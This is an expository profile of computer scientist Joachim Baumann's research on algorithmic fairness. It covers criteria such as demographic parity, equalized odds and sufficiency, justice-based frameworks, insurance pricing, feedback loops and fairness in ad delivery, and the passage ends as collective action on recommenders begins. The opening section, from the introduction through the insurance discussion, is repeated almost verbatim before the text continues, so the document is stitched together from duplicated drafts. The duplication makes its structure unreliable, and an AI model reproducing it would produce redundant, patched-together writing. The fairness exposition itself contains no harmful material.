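# Joachim Baumann: from fairness research in Zurich to language models in social science

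## Fairness criteria and their moral basis: the first Zurich years, to 2023

Joachim Baumann is a Swiss computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems affect the people they score and sort and, more recently, how language models affect the research that relies on them. Baumann received a doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2025 and is now a postdoc at Stanford, according to the profile *Joachim Baumann* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

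Baumann's early work is in algorithmic fairness, the study of when computer-assisted decisions about loans, jobs or prison release treat social groups unjustly. The field's main tools are group fairness criteria, statistical conditions that compare how a decision system treats groups such as women and men. Many such criteria exist, they conflict, and the technical literature seldom ties them to a theory of justice. Baumann's papers up to 2023 are about what a criterion means morally and what happens to people when a decision-maker has to satisfy it.

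### People and projects

Baumann's doctorate seems to have begun around 2021. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, listed him as a third-year PhD student during an internship in the city, and his paper with Celestine Mendler-Dünner, a member of the institute's team, came out in 2024. His publication record is consistent with this start date. The dblp entry *Joachim Baumann 0002* lists one 2021 paper, on how used-car dealers can profit from trustworthy car data, followed by a series of fairness papers from 2022 on.

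Anikó Hannák supervised Baumann's doctorate in the Social Computing Group of the University of Zurich's Department of Informatics, according to the MilaNLP Lab's page *Joachim Baumann*. Hannák studies the behaviour of search engines, online shops and job sites, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr. Anikó Hannák*. Baumann had a second affiliation at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, where the staff page *Joachim Baumann* gives the research focus as "Smart Services and Maintenance". Baumann worked there with Christoph Heitz of the School of Engineering, who co-wrote most of the early fairness papers and later served as one of the thesis examiners. The philosophy came largely from Michele Loi, then at the Polytechnic University of Milan. In the acknowledgments of the thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) thanks Loi for a "wonderful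 glimpse into the fascinating world of philosophy".

### A prediction and a rule for using it

A bank can use a model to estimate $p$, the probability that a loan applicant will repay, from the applicant's data. The bank then needs a rule for approving or rejecting the loan based on $p$. The model and the rule together form the decision system. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that only the whole system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction that nobody acts on does not affect anyone.

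Their loan example shows how much the rule matters. If a repaid loan earns the bank $\alpha$, a default costs it $\beta$, and the same money would earn $\gamma$ in another line of business, the bank does best to lend whenever

$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=7$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=0$, the cut-off is 0.3. If the other line of business starts to pay 2, the cut-off rises to 0.5. The model has not changed, but different applicants now get loans, and the gap between women and men among them may have widened or narrowed. So it makes little sense to call a model fair before somebody has set the decision rule.

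Scantamburlo and colleagues assign the two parts to two roles, which in practice often sit in different departments or companies. The decision-maker (a bank manager, a doctor) decides which groups to compare, which criterion to apply and how much profit to give up for it. The prediction-modeler (a data scientist, a software supplier) must give the decision-maker a meaningful and robust prediction, along with any information needed to address fairness. This division is also why the Zurich group prefers post-processing, which changes the decision rule but not the model, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. The alternatives, altering the training data or constraining the training, work only if the modeler knows in advance what rule the decision-maker will use.

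The division is useful but a little too simple. One of the cases in the thesis is a US healthcare algorithm that used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, so fewer Black patients got support. A hospital manager who doesn't know about the stand-in can't fix the problem by moving a cut-off. The division could be defended by saying that a forecast of the wrong quantity isn't the "meaningful" prediction the modeler owes, but then a good part of the responsibility for fairness lies with the modeler.

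### Three criteria and why they collide

Write $D=1$ for a positive decision, $Y=1$ for the outcome the system tries to predict (the loan gets repaid), and $A$ for the group. $Y$ is unknown at the moment of decision. Most group fairness criteria belong to one of three families:

| Criterion | Condition | For loans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (independence) | $P(D=1 \mid A=0)=P(D=1 \mid A=1)$ | Both groups get loans at the same rate |
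| Equalized odds (separation) | $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=0)=P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=1)$ for $y=0,1$ | Among people who would repay, both groups get loans at the same rate; likewise among people who would default |
| Sufficiency | $P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=0)=P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=1)$ for $d=0,1$ | Among borrowers, both groups repay at the same rate; among rejected applicants, both would have repaid at the same rate |

The part of sufficiency that concerns selected people is called PPV parity, after the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. The part that concerns rejected people is parity of the false omission rate (FOR).

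All three sound reasonable, but two of them conflicted in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that gives US judges scores for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates equalized odds. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the right tests were PPV and FOR parity, and that COMPAS passed them.

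Both sides could be right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the share of a group with $Y=1$ its base rate, $\pi$. Under equalized odds the system selects the same share $t$ of the people with $Y=1$ in each group, and the same share $f$ of the people with $Y=0$. A group's PPV is then

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)},$$

which rises with $\pi$. Put $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$. A group with a base rate of 0.5 gets a PPV of 0.8, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 gets 0.5, so sufficiency fails. Demographic parity fails too, since the system selects 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. Nor can demographic parity and sufficiency hold together: a group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its FOR, weighted by how many people the system selects and rejects, so if all of those match across groups, the base rates must match as well. A flawless predictor would reconcile equalized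 odds with sufficiency, but it would still select more people from the group with the higher base rate. Outside such special cases somebody has to choose.

### Four choices behind every criterion

What is somebody choosing, then? Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break the answer into four parts. (Corinna Hertweck, like Baumann at both Zurich institutions, was joint first author; Loi and Heitz were the others.)

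They first define the benefit by giving each of the four combinations of decision and outcome a number for how good or bad it is for the person affected. A loan can then be worth more to someone who will repay it than to someone it will ruin. Next, they choose the groups to compare, which should be socially salient and whose membership should plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. Third, they choose the "claim differentiator" $J$, the feature that can justify inequality. People who share a value of $J$ have the same moral claim to the benefit.

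That leaves the pattern of justice. An egalitarian wants the expected benefit $U$ to be equal across groups among people with equal claims:

$$E(U \mid J=j, A=0)=E(U \mid J=j, A=1).$$

Political philosophers have proposed other patterns. Under maximin, which John Rawls defended, the best rule is the one that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and inequality is acceptable if it helps that group. Prioritarians add up everyone's benefit but give extra weight to the worst-off group. Sufficientarians, whose view is unrelated to the sufficiency criterion, require only that each group reach some minimum.

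Baumann and colleagues prove that the standard criteria are all special cases of the egalitarian pattern. Demographic parity follows if a positive decision is worth the same to everyone and nothing justifies inequality. For equalized odds, the claim differentiator is the true outcome $Y$. A bank that lends at equal rates to women and men who would repay has therefore assumed that a loan is worth the same to all of them, that people who would default have no claim that counts, and that equality is worth having even if both groups end up worse off. Each of these assumptions can be disputed, and none is visible from the formula alone.

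The last assumption is open to a long-standing objection to egalitarianism, that it permits levelling down, or reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The paper's example is a cancer drug. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a healthy life-year, while a treated patient loses 0.8 if there are side effects and nothing otherwise. Treatment therefore improves a patient's expected outcome only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 0.5, which is the cut-off the hospital uses. Minority patients are more prone to side effects, so a smaller share of them get the drug. To satisfy demographic parity, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, withhold it from majority patients whom it would probably help, or both. Maximin avoids this because the hospital's existing rule already gives each group its best expected outcome.

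The example works partly because of the numbers chosen. If the hospital were saving money and treated only patients above 0.7, minority patients between 0.5 and 0.7 would gain from treatment, and parity could help them. But this rather supports the framework, because whether demographic parity helps or hurts depends on consequences that the criterion leaves out. The framework's main weakness is that someone has to put numbers on benefit and harm, which Baumann and colleagues concede is difficult in practice. They also compare only group averages, which can hide large differences within a group, and their framework can't accommodate theories such as Robert Nozick's, on which justice depends on how people acquired their holdings, not on how those holdings are distributed.

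Sufficiency looks odd under this analysis because its claim differentiator is $D$, the decision itself, as if being granted a loan gave a person a claim. This is hard to defend for loans, but it makes much more sense where $D$ is a price that the customer pays.

### Why insurance is different

Insurance is such a case. In *Fairness and risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) argue that sufficiency is the right criterion for insurance and that the other two are wrong. Here $D$ is the premium and $Y$ is what the customer claims in a year. Both are amounts rather than yes-or-no variables, so the criteria compare averages.

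Baumann and Loi base their argument on the premise that private insurance exists to let people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck. They call this chance solidarity, and they assume that private insurers owe nothing beyond it, in particular no "risk solidarity", in which low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones.

Demographic parity would require equal average premiums across groups. Suppose one group has two low-risk drivers and one high-risk driver, and the other has one low-risk driver and two high-risk drivers. To equalize the averages, the insurer must either charge drivers of equal risk different prices or charge everyone the same price. A single price is risk solidarity, and in a competitive market it drives low-risk customers away unless the state compels them to stay.

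Equalized odds would compare the premiums of people who made the same claims, but claims depend partly on luck. A careful driver who skidded on ice and a reckless driver who crashed may cost the insurer the same amount this year, though their risks were very different. If the mix of risks differs between groups, even an insurer who priced every risk perfectly would be expected to fail the test. Insurance is also meant to keep what people pay from depending on how their luck turns out.

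Sufficiency asks that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whatever their group:

$$E(Y \mid D=d, A=0)=E(Y \mid D=d, A=1).$$

If women and men both pay 800 dollars a year and the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice the cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread for the same price. Actuarial fairness, the traditional standard in insurance, goes further and requires each premium to equal that customer's own expected claims. Nobody can check this, because an individual's risk can't be observed. An insurer sees only claims and can estimate a person's risk only by grouping them with similar people. Sufficiency follows from actuarial fairness and can be tested on group averages. Failing the test therefore proves that prices are not actuarially fair, but passing it doesn't prove that they are, since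 overcharging and undercharging within a group can cancel out.

Baumann and Loi tried the test on a public dataset of 678,013 motor liability policies, with the age of the car standing in for a protected attribute. A pricing model without the car's age as an input put owners of cars less than ten years old at a systematic disadvantage. When they added the car's age, the disadvantage disappeared and the predictions improved very slightly. They warn that this need not happen with other data. Still, the result challenges the idea that hiding an attribute from a model makes it fair. It also raises a problem for European law, because the European Court of Justice has barred insurers from pricing by sex since 2012, so they could not use this remedy if the attribute were sex.

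The strongest objection is to the premise that customers owe each other only chance solidarity. Many people are not responsible for their high risk, yet sufficiency allows insurers to charge a group double if its claims are double. Baumann and Loi accept that people are not always responsible for their actual risk, and that some insurance, such as health insurance, may call for subsidies. They reply that society does not generally expect such subsidies in private insurance, and that they are not generally feasible there. Their case for sufficiency therefore depends on the premise, and I don't see how it could persuade someone who thinks motorists or homeowners owe each other more.

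## Fairness criteria and their moral basis: the first Zurich years, to 2023

Joachim Baumann is a Swiss computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems affect the people they score and sort and, more recently, how language models affect the research that relies on them. Baumann received a doctorate from the University of Zurich in 2025 and is now a postdoc at Stanford, according to Baumann's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

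Baumann's early work is in algorithmic fairness, the study of when computer-assisted decisions about loans, jobs or prison release treat social groups unjustly. The field's main tools are group fairness criteria, statistical conditions that compare how a decision system treats groups such as women and men. There are many such criteria, they conflict with one another, and the technical literature seldom ties them to any theory of justice. Baumann's papers up to 2023 examine what a criterion means morally and what happens to people when a decision-maker has to satisfy it.

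### People and projects

Baumann seems to have begun his doctorate around 2021. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute, listed him as a third-year PhD student during an internship in the city, and his paper with Celestine Mendler-Dünner, a member of the team there, came out in 2024. His publication record also fits a start around 2021. The dblp entry *Joachim Baumann 0002* lists one paper from that year, about how used-car dealers can profit from trustworthy car data, followed by several fairness papers from 2022 on.

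Anikó Hannák supervised Baumann's doctorate in the Social Computing Group of the university's Department of Informatics, according to the MilaNLP Lab's page *Joachim Baumann*. Hannák studies search engines, online shops and job sites, according to the University of Zurich's page *Prof. Dr. Anikó Hannák*. Baumann had a second affiliation at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) in Winterthur, where ZHAW's staff page *Joachim Baumann* lists the research focus as "Smart Services and Maintenance". Baumann's connection there was Christoph Heitz, who co-wrote most of the early fairness papers and later served as one of the thesis examiners. The philosophy came largely from Michele Loi, then at the Polytechnic University of Milan. Baumann thanks Loi in the acknowledgments of the thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), for a "wonderful glimpse into the fascinating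 world of philosophy".

### A prediction and a rule for using it

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that only a whole decision system can be fair or unfair, because a prediction that nobody acts on affects no one. In bank lending, for example, the system consists of a model and a decision rule. The model uses an applicant's data to estimate $p$, the probability of repayment, and the rule uses $p$ to determine whether the bank grants the loan.

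Their loan example shows how much the rule matters. If a repaid loan earns the bank $\alpha$, a default costs it $\beta$, and the same money would earn $\gamma$ in another line of business, the bank does best to lend whenever

$$p > \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=7$, $\beta=3$ and $\gamma=0$, the cut-off is 0.3. If the other line of business starts to pay 2, the cut-off rises to 0.5. The model is unchanged, but different applicants now get loans, and the gap between women and men among them may have widened or narrowed. So it makes little sense to call a model fair before somebody has set the decision rule.

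Scantamburlo and colleagues assign the two parts to two roles, often held by people in different departments or companies. The decision-maker (a bank manager, a doctor) decides which groups to compare, which criterion to apply and how much profit to give up for it. The prediction-modeler (a data scientist, a software supplier) is responsible for providing a meaningful and robust prediction and any information the decision-maker needs to address fairness. This division is also why they favour post-processing, which changes the decision rule but not the model, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. The alternatives, altering the training data or constraining the training, work only if the modeler knows in advance what rule the decision-maker will use.

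The division is useful but a little too simple. One of the cases in Baumann's thesis is a US healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, so fewer Black patients got support. A hospital manager who doesn't know about the stand-in cannot fix that by moving a cut-off. If a forecast of the wrong quantity isn't the "meaningful" prediction the modeler owes, then the modeler bears a good part of the responsibility for fairness.

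### Three criteria and why they collide

Write $D=1$ for a positive decision, $Y=1$ for the outcome the system tries to predict (the borrower repays), and $A$ for the group. $Y$ is unknown at the moment of decision. Most group fairness criteria belong to one of three families:

| Criterion | Condition | For loans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (independence) | $P(D=1 \mid A=0)=P(D=1 \mid A=1)$ | Both groups get loans at the same rate |
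| Equalized odds (separation) | $P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=0)=P(D=1 \mid Y=y, A=1)$ for $y=0,1$ | Among people who would repay, both groups get loans at the same rate; likewise among people who would default |
| Sufficiency | $P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=0)=P(Y=1 \mid D=d, A=1)$ for $d=0,1$ | Among borrowers, both groups repay at the same rate; among rejected applicants, both would have repaid at the same rate |

The half of sufficiency that concerns selected people is called PPV parity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who turn out to have the predicted outcome. The half that concerns rejected people is parity of the false omission rate (FOR).

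All three criteria sound reasonable, but two of them conflicted in a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that gives US judges scores for the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which violates equalized odds. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the right tests were PPV and FOR parity, and that COMPAS passed them.

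Both sides could be right, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call the share of a group with $Y=1$ its base rate, $\pi$. Under equalized odds the system selects the same share $t$ of the people with $Y=1$ in each group, and the same share $f$ of the people with $Y=0$. A group's PPV is then

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)},$$

which rises with $\pi$. Put $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$. A group with a base rate of 0.5 gets a PPV of 0.8, and a group with a base rate of 0.2 gets 0.5, so sufficiency fails. Demographic parity fails too, since the system selects 50% of the first group and 32% of the second. Nor can demographic parity and sufficiency hold together: a group's base rate is the average of its PPV and its FOR, weighted by how many people the system selects and rejects, so if all of those match across groups, the base rates must match as well. A flawless predictor would reconcile equalized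 odds with sufficiency, but it would still select more people from the group with the higher base rate. Outside such special cases somebody has to choose.

### Four choices behind every criterion

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, break that choice into four. (Corinna Hertweck, like Baumann at both Zurich institutions, was joint first author; Loi and Heitz were the others.)

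They first define the benefit by giving each of the four combinations of decision and outcome a number for how good or bad it is for the person affected. A loan to someone who will repay it can then be worth more than a loan to someone who won't. They next specify the groups to compare, which should be socially salient and whose membership should plausibly have at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome. They also specify a "claim differentiator" $J$, the feature that justifies inequality. People who share a value of $J$ have the same moral claim to the benefit, while people who differ in it may not.

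That leaves the pattern of justice. An egalitarian wants the expected benefit $U$ to be equal across groups among people with equal claims:

$$E(U \mid J=j, A=0)=E(U \mid J=j, A=1).$$

Political philosophy offers other patterns. Under maximin, which John Rawls defended, the best rule is the one that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, and inequality is acceptable if it helps that group. Prioritarians add up everybody's benefit but give the worst-off group extra weight. Sufficientarians, whose view is unrelated to the sufficiency criterion, require only that each group reach some minimum.

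Baumann and colleagues prove that the standard criteria are all special cases of the egalitarian pattern. Demographic parity follows if a positive decision is worth the same to everyone and nothing justifies inequality. For equalized odds, the claim differentiator is the true outcome $Y$. A bank that equalizes loan rates among women and men who would repay has therefore made three disputable assumptions that are not visible in the formula: that a loan is worth the same to all of them, that the claims of people who would default don't count, and that equality is worth having even if both groups end up worse off.

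The last assumption is open to a standard objection to egalitarianism, levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The paper's example is a cancer drug. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a healthy life-year. A treated patient loses nothing if there are no side effects and 0.8 if there are. A patient can expect to gain from treatment only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 0.5, which is the cut-off the hospital uses. Minority patients are more prone to side effects, so fewer of them get the drug. Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat minority patients who can expect to lose by it, or withhold the drug from majority patients who can expect to gain, or both. Maximin avoids this, since the hospital's existing rule already gives each group the best result it can expect.

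The example works partly because of the numbers chosen. If the hospital were saving money and treated only patients above 0.7, minority patients between 0.5 and 0.7 would gain from treatment, and parity could help them. But that rather supports the framework, because it shows that whether demographic parity helps or hurts depends on consequences that the criterion leaves out. The framework's weakness is that it needs numbers for benefit and harm, which Baumann and colleagues concede are difficult to supply in practice. They also compare only group averages, which can hide large differences inside a group, and they do not account for theories such as Robert Nozick's, in which justice depends on how people acquired their holdings.

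Sufficiency looks odd in this analysis because its claim differentiator is the decision itself, $D$, as if receiving a loan gave a person a claim. This is hard to defend for loans, but it makes much more sense when $D$ is a price that the customer pays.

### Why insurance is different

Baumann and Loi (2023) argue in *Fairness and risk* that sufficiency is the right criterion for private insurance and that the other two are wrong. Here $D$ is the premium and $Y$ is what the customer claims in a year. Both are amounts of money, so the criteria compare averages.

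Baumann and Loi base the argument on the premise that private insurance exists so that people who face similar risks can agree to share the cost of bad luck, which they call chance solidarity. They assume that private insurers owe nothing beyond this, and in particular no "risk solidarity", in which low-risk customers subsidize high-risk ones.

Demographic parity would require equal average premiums across groups. Suppose one group has two low-risk drivers and one high-risk driver, and the other has one low-risk driver and two high-risk drivers. If drivers of equal risk pay equal prices, the averages can match only if low-risk and high-risk drivers also pay the same. The insurer must therefore either charge drivers of equal risk different prices or charge everyone a single price. A single price is risk solidarity, and in a competitive market it drives low-risk customers away unless the state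 compels them to stay.

Equalized odds would compare the premiums of people who made the same claims, but claims depend partly on luck. A careful driver who skidded on ice and a reckless one who crashed may cost the insurer the same amount this year, even though their risks were very different. If the mix of risks differs between groups, even an insurer who priced every risk perfectly would be expected to fail the test. Comparing people by their claims also conflicts with the purpose of insurance, which is to keep what people pay from depending on how their luck turns out.

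Sufficiency asks that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims whatever their group:

$$E(Y \mid D=d, A=0)=E(Y \mid D=d, A=1).$$

If women and men both pay 800 dollars a year and the men's expected claims are twice as high, the men get twice the cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread for the same price. Actuarial fairness, the traditional standard in insurance, is stricter and requires each premium to equal that customer's own expected claims. Nobody can check this, because insurers observe only claims and can estimate a person's risk only by grouping them with similar people. Sufficiency follows from actuarial fairness and can be tested on group averages, so a failed test is evidence that prices are not actuarially fair. Passing is much weaker evidence of actuarial fairness, since overcharging and undercharging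 within a group can cancel out.

Baumann and Loi tried the test on a public dataset of 678,013 motor liability policies, using the car's age in place of a protected attribute. A pricing model without the car's age put owners of cars less than ten years old at a systematic disadvantage. When they gave the model the car's age, the gap disappeared and the predictions improved very slightly. They warn that this need not happen with other data, but the result is evidence against the idea that hiding an attribute from a model makes it fair. It also raises a problem for European law, because the European Court of Justice barred insurers from pricing by sex in 2012, so they could not use this remedy if the attribute were sex.

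The strongest objection is to the premise. Many people did nothing to bring their risk on themselves, yet sufficiency allows insurers to charge a group double if its claims are double. Baumann and Loi accept that people are not always responsible for their actual risk, and that some insurance, such as health insurance, may call for subsidies. They answer that society does not generally expect such subsidies from private insurers. The conclusion that sufficiency is the criterion to use therefore depends on customers owing each other only chance solidarity. The argument offers little to persuade someone who thinks that motorists or homeowners owe each other more.

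Draft rules in Colorado and New York required insurers to test for discrimination but did not define fairness, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*. In philosophy, a short commentary, *Algorithmic Fairness, Risk, and the Dominant Protective Agency* (2023), connects the debate over fairness to Nozick's derivation of the minimal state.

### When equal hit rates shut out the best candidates

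Sufficiency works much worse for yes-or-no decisions. Researchers already knew that a profit-seeking decision-maker best satisfies demographic parity by setting a separate minimum score for each group. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) worked out the best rules for sufficiency and its two halves. They found that under PPV parity, the best rule for one group can be a *maximum* score, so that the decision-maker accepts that group's weakest candidates and rejects its strongest.

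Requiring both groups to meet a given PPV fixes the average success probability of the people selected, and therefore the average profit per person. Total profit then depends only on how many people are selected, so if the average profit is positive, the decision-maker selects as many people as possible from each group while meeting the target. If the target is above the group's base rate, the decision-maker starts with the candidate most likely to succeed and works down until the average falls to the target. If the target is below the base rate, selecting everyone would make the average too high, so the decision-maker leaves out those most likely to succeed, which lowers the average to the target while excluding the fewest people. The decision-maker repeats this for every possible target and chooses the most profitable one.

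In a small constructed example, selecting a person with success probability $p$ is worth $p-0.4$. Group A has ten people, all at 0.5. Group B has four, at 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. With no constraint, the decision-maker selects everyone, for a total of 1.8, but the PPVs are then 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B. Equalizing them means lowering B's PPV to 0.5, because everyone in A is at 0.5. Any selection from B that includes the 0.9 person averages at least 0.6, so that person must be left out. The best remaining choice is to select the other three, which is worth 0.3 and brings the total with A to 1.3. Selecting nobody from A and everyone from B would yield only 0.8, and Baumann and colleagues rule it out anyway because a group with nobody selected has no PPV. The decision-maker therefore rejects the strongest candidate, because selecting the ten people in A is worth more.

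In their simulations, this extreme result appeared when the group with the higher base rate was a tenth the size of the other. The best rule accepted members of the smaller group with scores up to 0.84 and refused those with higher scores. A milder result, which may matter more in practice, appeared when the groups were equal in size. PPV parity raised the cut-off from 0.30 to 0.44 for the group with the lower base rate and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.08 for the other group.

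The COMPAS data gave a similar result. For a decision-maker who considers releasing a future reoffender far worse than detaining someone harmless, the best single cut-off for detention was a risk of 0.15. Imposing PPV parity raised it to 0.27 for white defendants and lowered it to 0.05 for everyone else, so nearly all non-white defendants would stay in jail. With the weights reversed, the PPVs were almost equal without the constraint, and imposing it changed very little. The same model can therefore pass or fail PPV parity depending on the cut-off, which undercuts Northpointe's defence of its tool. These results assume a decision-maker who cares only about the payoff and the constraint, and who may set different cut-offs by group. A real bank might not dare to refuse its best applicants openly, but a regulator who imposes PPV parity gives it a reason to.

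Full sufficiency adds the condition on rejected people, and meeting it nearly always puts someone at a disadvantage within their own group. Suppose group A has people whose chances of success are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the decision-maker selects the top two. The selected average 0.7 and the rejected 0.3. Group B has people at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Selecting its top three also gives an average of 0.7, but the two rejected average 0.1. The only way to match both of A's averages is to select the people at 0.9 and 0.5 and reject the rest, so a person with a 70% chance of success loses out to one with a 50% chance from the same group. Baumann and colleagues prove that the most profitable rule under sufficiency, if one exists, passes over people with better chances for people with worse ones in every group but one.

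Insurers can avoid the problem because they set a price for each customer and need not turn anyone away, whereas a bank that can only approve or reject applicants cannot. A premium that tracks risk accurately in both groups satisfies sufficiency and still charges the safer driver less.

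## Research stays, platforms and public services, 2023 to 2025

From 2023 on, Baumann worked increasingly on systems that change the people and the data they depend on. The fairness papers described so far mostly treat a decision, such as a bank approving or rejecting a loan, as a single event. But a rejected applicant may stop applying, and the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. Both effects affect the next year's model. The two largest projects on such systems came out of stays away from Zurich.

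### Carnegie Mellon and Tübingen

Baumann spent the summer of 2022 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on the Data Science for Social Good fellowship. Work begun there became *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024), with Catalina Vajiac, Arun Frey, Baumann and Abigail Smith as joint first authors. In his thesis, Baumann counts two of the paper's other authors, Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon and Kit Rodolfa, among his mentors.

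Baumann's second stay was an internship in the Social Foundations of Computation department of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen also listed him as an affiliate of its Algorithms and Society group. The internship was probably under way by April 2024, when he and Celestine Mendler-Dünner released the first version of the playlist study they wrote there. Mendler-Dünner, Moritz Hardt and two others had introduced the idea behind the study a year earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner both mentored Baumann in Tübingen, and Mendler-Dünner later became one of his thesis examiners.

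### What a decision does to the next one

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe automated decision-making as a chain. A person enters the pool. The person has certain real attributes, some of which show up as measurable features. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. Later an outcome appears, and the features and outcome may go into the data for the next model. A feedback loop exists when the decision changes one of the other links. Lending can produce all five types:

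| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pool | Members of a group with many rejections stop applying | Representation: the data no longer match the population |
| Individual | A person's real attributes | A rejection leaves a business less able to repay in future | Historical: the data are accurate but record past unfairness |
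| Feature | The measured attributes | Repaying a loan raises the credit score | Measurement: the data are a poor stand-in for what matters |
| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |
| ML model | The data for retraining | The bank sees repayment only from people it lent to | Representation |

One of the paper's examples is a voice assistant that works better for native speakers than for non-native speakers. Some non-native speakers stop using it, so the company collects recordings mostly from native speakers and retrains the assistant on those. The new version is worse for the non-native speakers who stayed, and more of them leave. The company may never notice, because the people it serves badly no longer appear in its data.

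Pagan and colleagues also simulated a sampling loop on a platform with 1,000 users, 504 of them from a group less interested in the content on offer. Users who got no recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had 89 members. The result shows how far such a loop can go, but not how fast a real platform would lose people, since few users quit over one missing recommendation. In another simulation, feedback removed a bias. The platform initially underestimated one group's interest, and the clicks it recorded gradually corrected the estimate.

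Real datasets usually contain several biases at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each. Bias on Demand, an open-source tool that Baumann presented in 2023 with Alessandro Castelnovo, Riccardo Crupi, Nicole Inverardi and Daniele Regoli, lets researchers generate artificial data with a chosen type of bias. According to Baumann's summary of the experiments, post-processing works for many types of bias but works poorly when the outcome itself is badly measured. This is to be expected, because if police arrest one group more readily for the same offences, a court that adjusts its cut-offs to equalize error rates equalizes errors in predicting arrests rather than crime.

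### Who pays for fair advertising

Advertising platforms influence who hears about a job or a flat. Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to something close to demographic parity for housing ads. The people who see an ad must be similar in sex, race and age to the people eligible to see it. Outsiders cannot test other rules on Meta's system, so Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues built a simulation in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024).

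In the model, a platform fills each slot with a job ad or something else. The job ad earns $\alpha$ if the user clicks, which happens with probability $p$, and the alternative earns $\beta$. The platform does best by showing the job ad when $p > \beta/\alpha$, a cut-off rule like the bank's. Each run had 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The four scenarios covered no difference between the sexes, a higher $\beta$ for women because other advertisers compete for their attention, a lower chance that women click, and both differences together.

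When the groups did not differ, fairness cost the platform nothing. When women were less likely to click, the cost depended heavily on the fairness criterion. In the most extreme case, where women clicked 0.5% of the time on average and men 4.8%, demographic parity cost the platform 4% of its earnings from the slots in question. PPV parity, which here means equal click rates among the people who see the ad, cost about 0.01%. Equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people who would click, also cost about 0.01%. These costs rise if people click more often overall.

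The low cost of PPV parity is a weak argument for it, though, because the criterion takes people's clicking habits as given. Women may ignore ads for certain jobs because nobody has ever offered them such jobs. In the feedback paper's terms, the platform would then be accepting the result of an earlier individual feedback loop.

Levelling down, in which the groups become equal because men lose the ad and women gain nothing, appeared when competition for women's attention was strong. Suppose a click on the job ad earns the platform 0.2, and the alternative earns 0.03 for a man. Without parity, no woman sees the job ad if the alternative for her earns more than 0.2, however likely she is to click. With parity, the platform must show the job ad to one woman for every man. Each pair earns at most 0.4 from the job ad, while the alternatives would earn 0.03 for the man plus whatever the woman's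 earns. Once the woman's alternative earns more than 0.37, the platform does best to show the job ad to nobody. In the simulations, this had already happened at 0.353.

Baumann and colleagues then required the platform to show the job ad as often as it had before the fairness rule. Women now saw more ads and men fewer, and the platform bore the cost, which was higher than without the requirement. In practice, a platform could still pass that cost on to advertisers unless a regulator stopped it. They therefore advise auditors to check how a platform reached parity as well as whether it did. The model leaves out the auction and measures benefit only by counting the people who see the ad. Still, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the terms of Meta's settlement allow it to reduce disparities by cutting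 overall access to opportunities.

### Fans against the recommender

All of this depends on the platform or a regulator wanting to change the system. In algorithmic collective action, users instead coordinate the data they supply to change what a learning system does. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked whether fans could get a little-known artist recommended more often by adding one song to their playlists.

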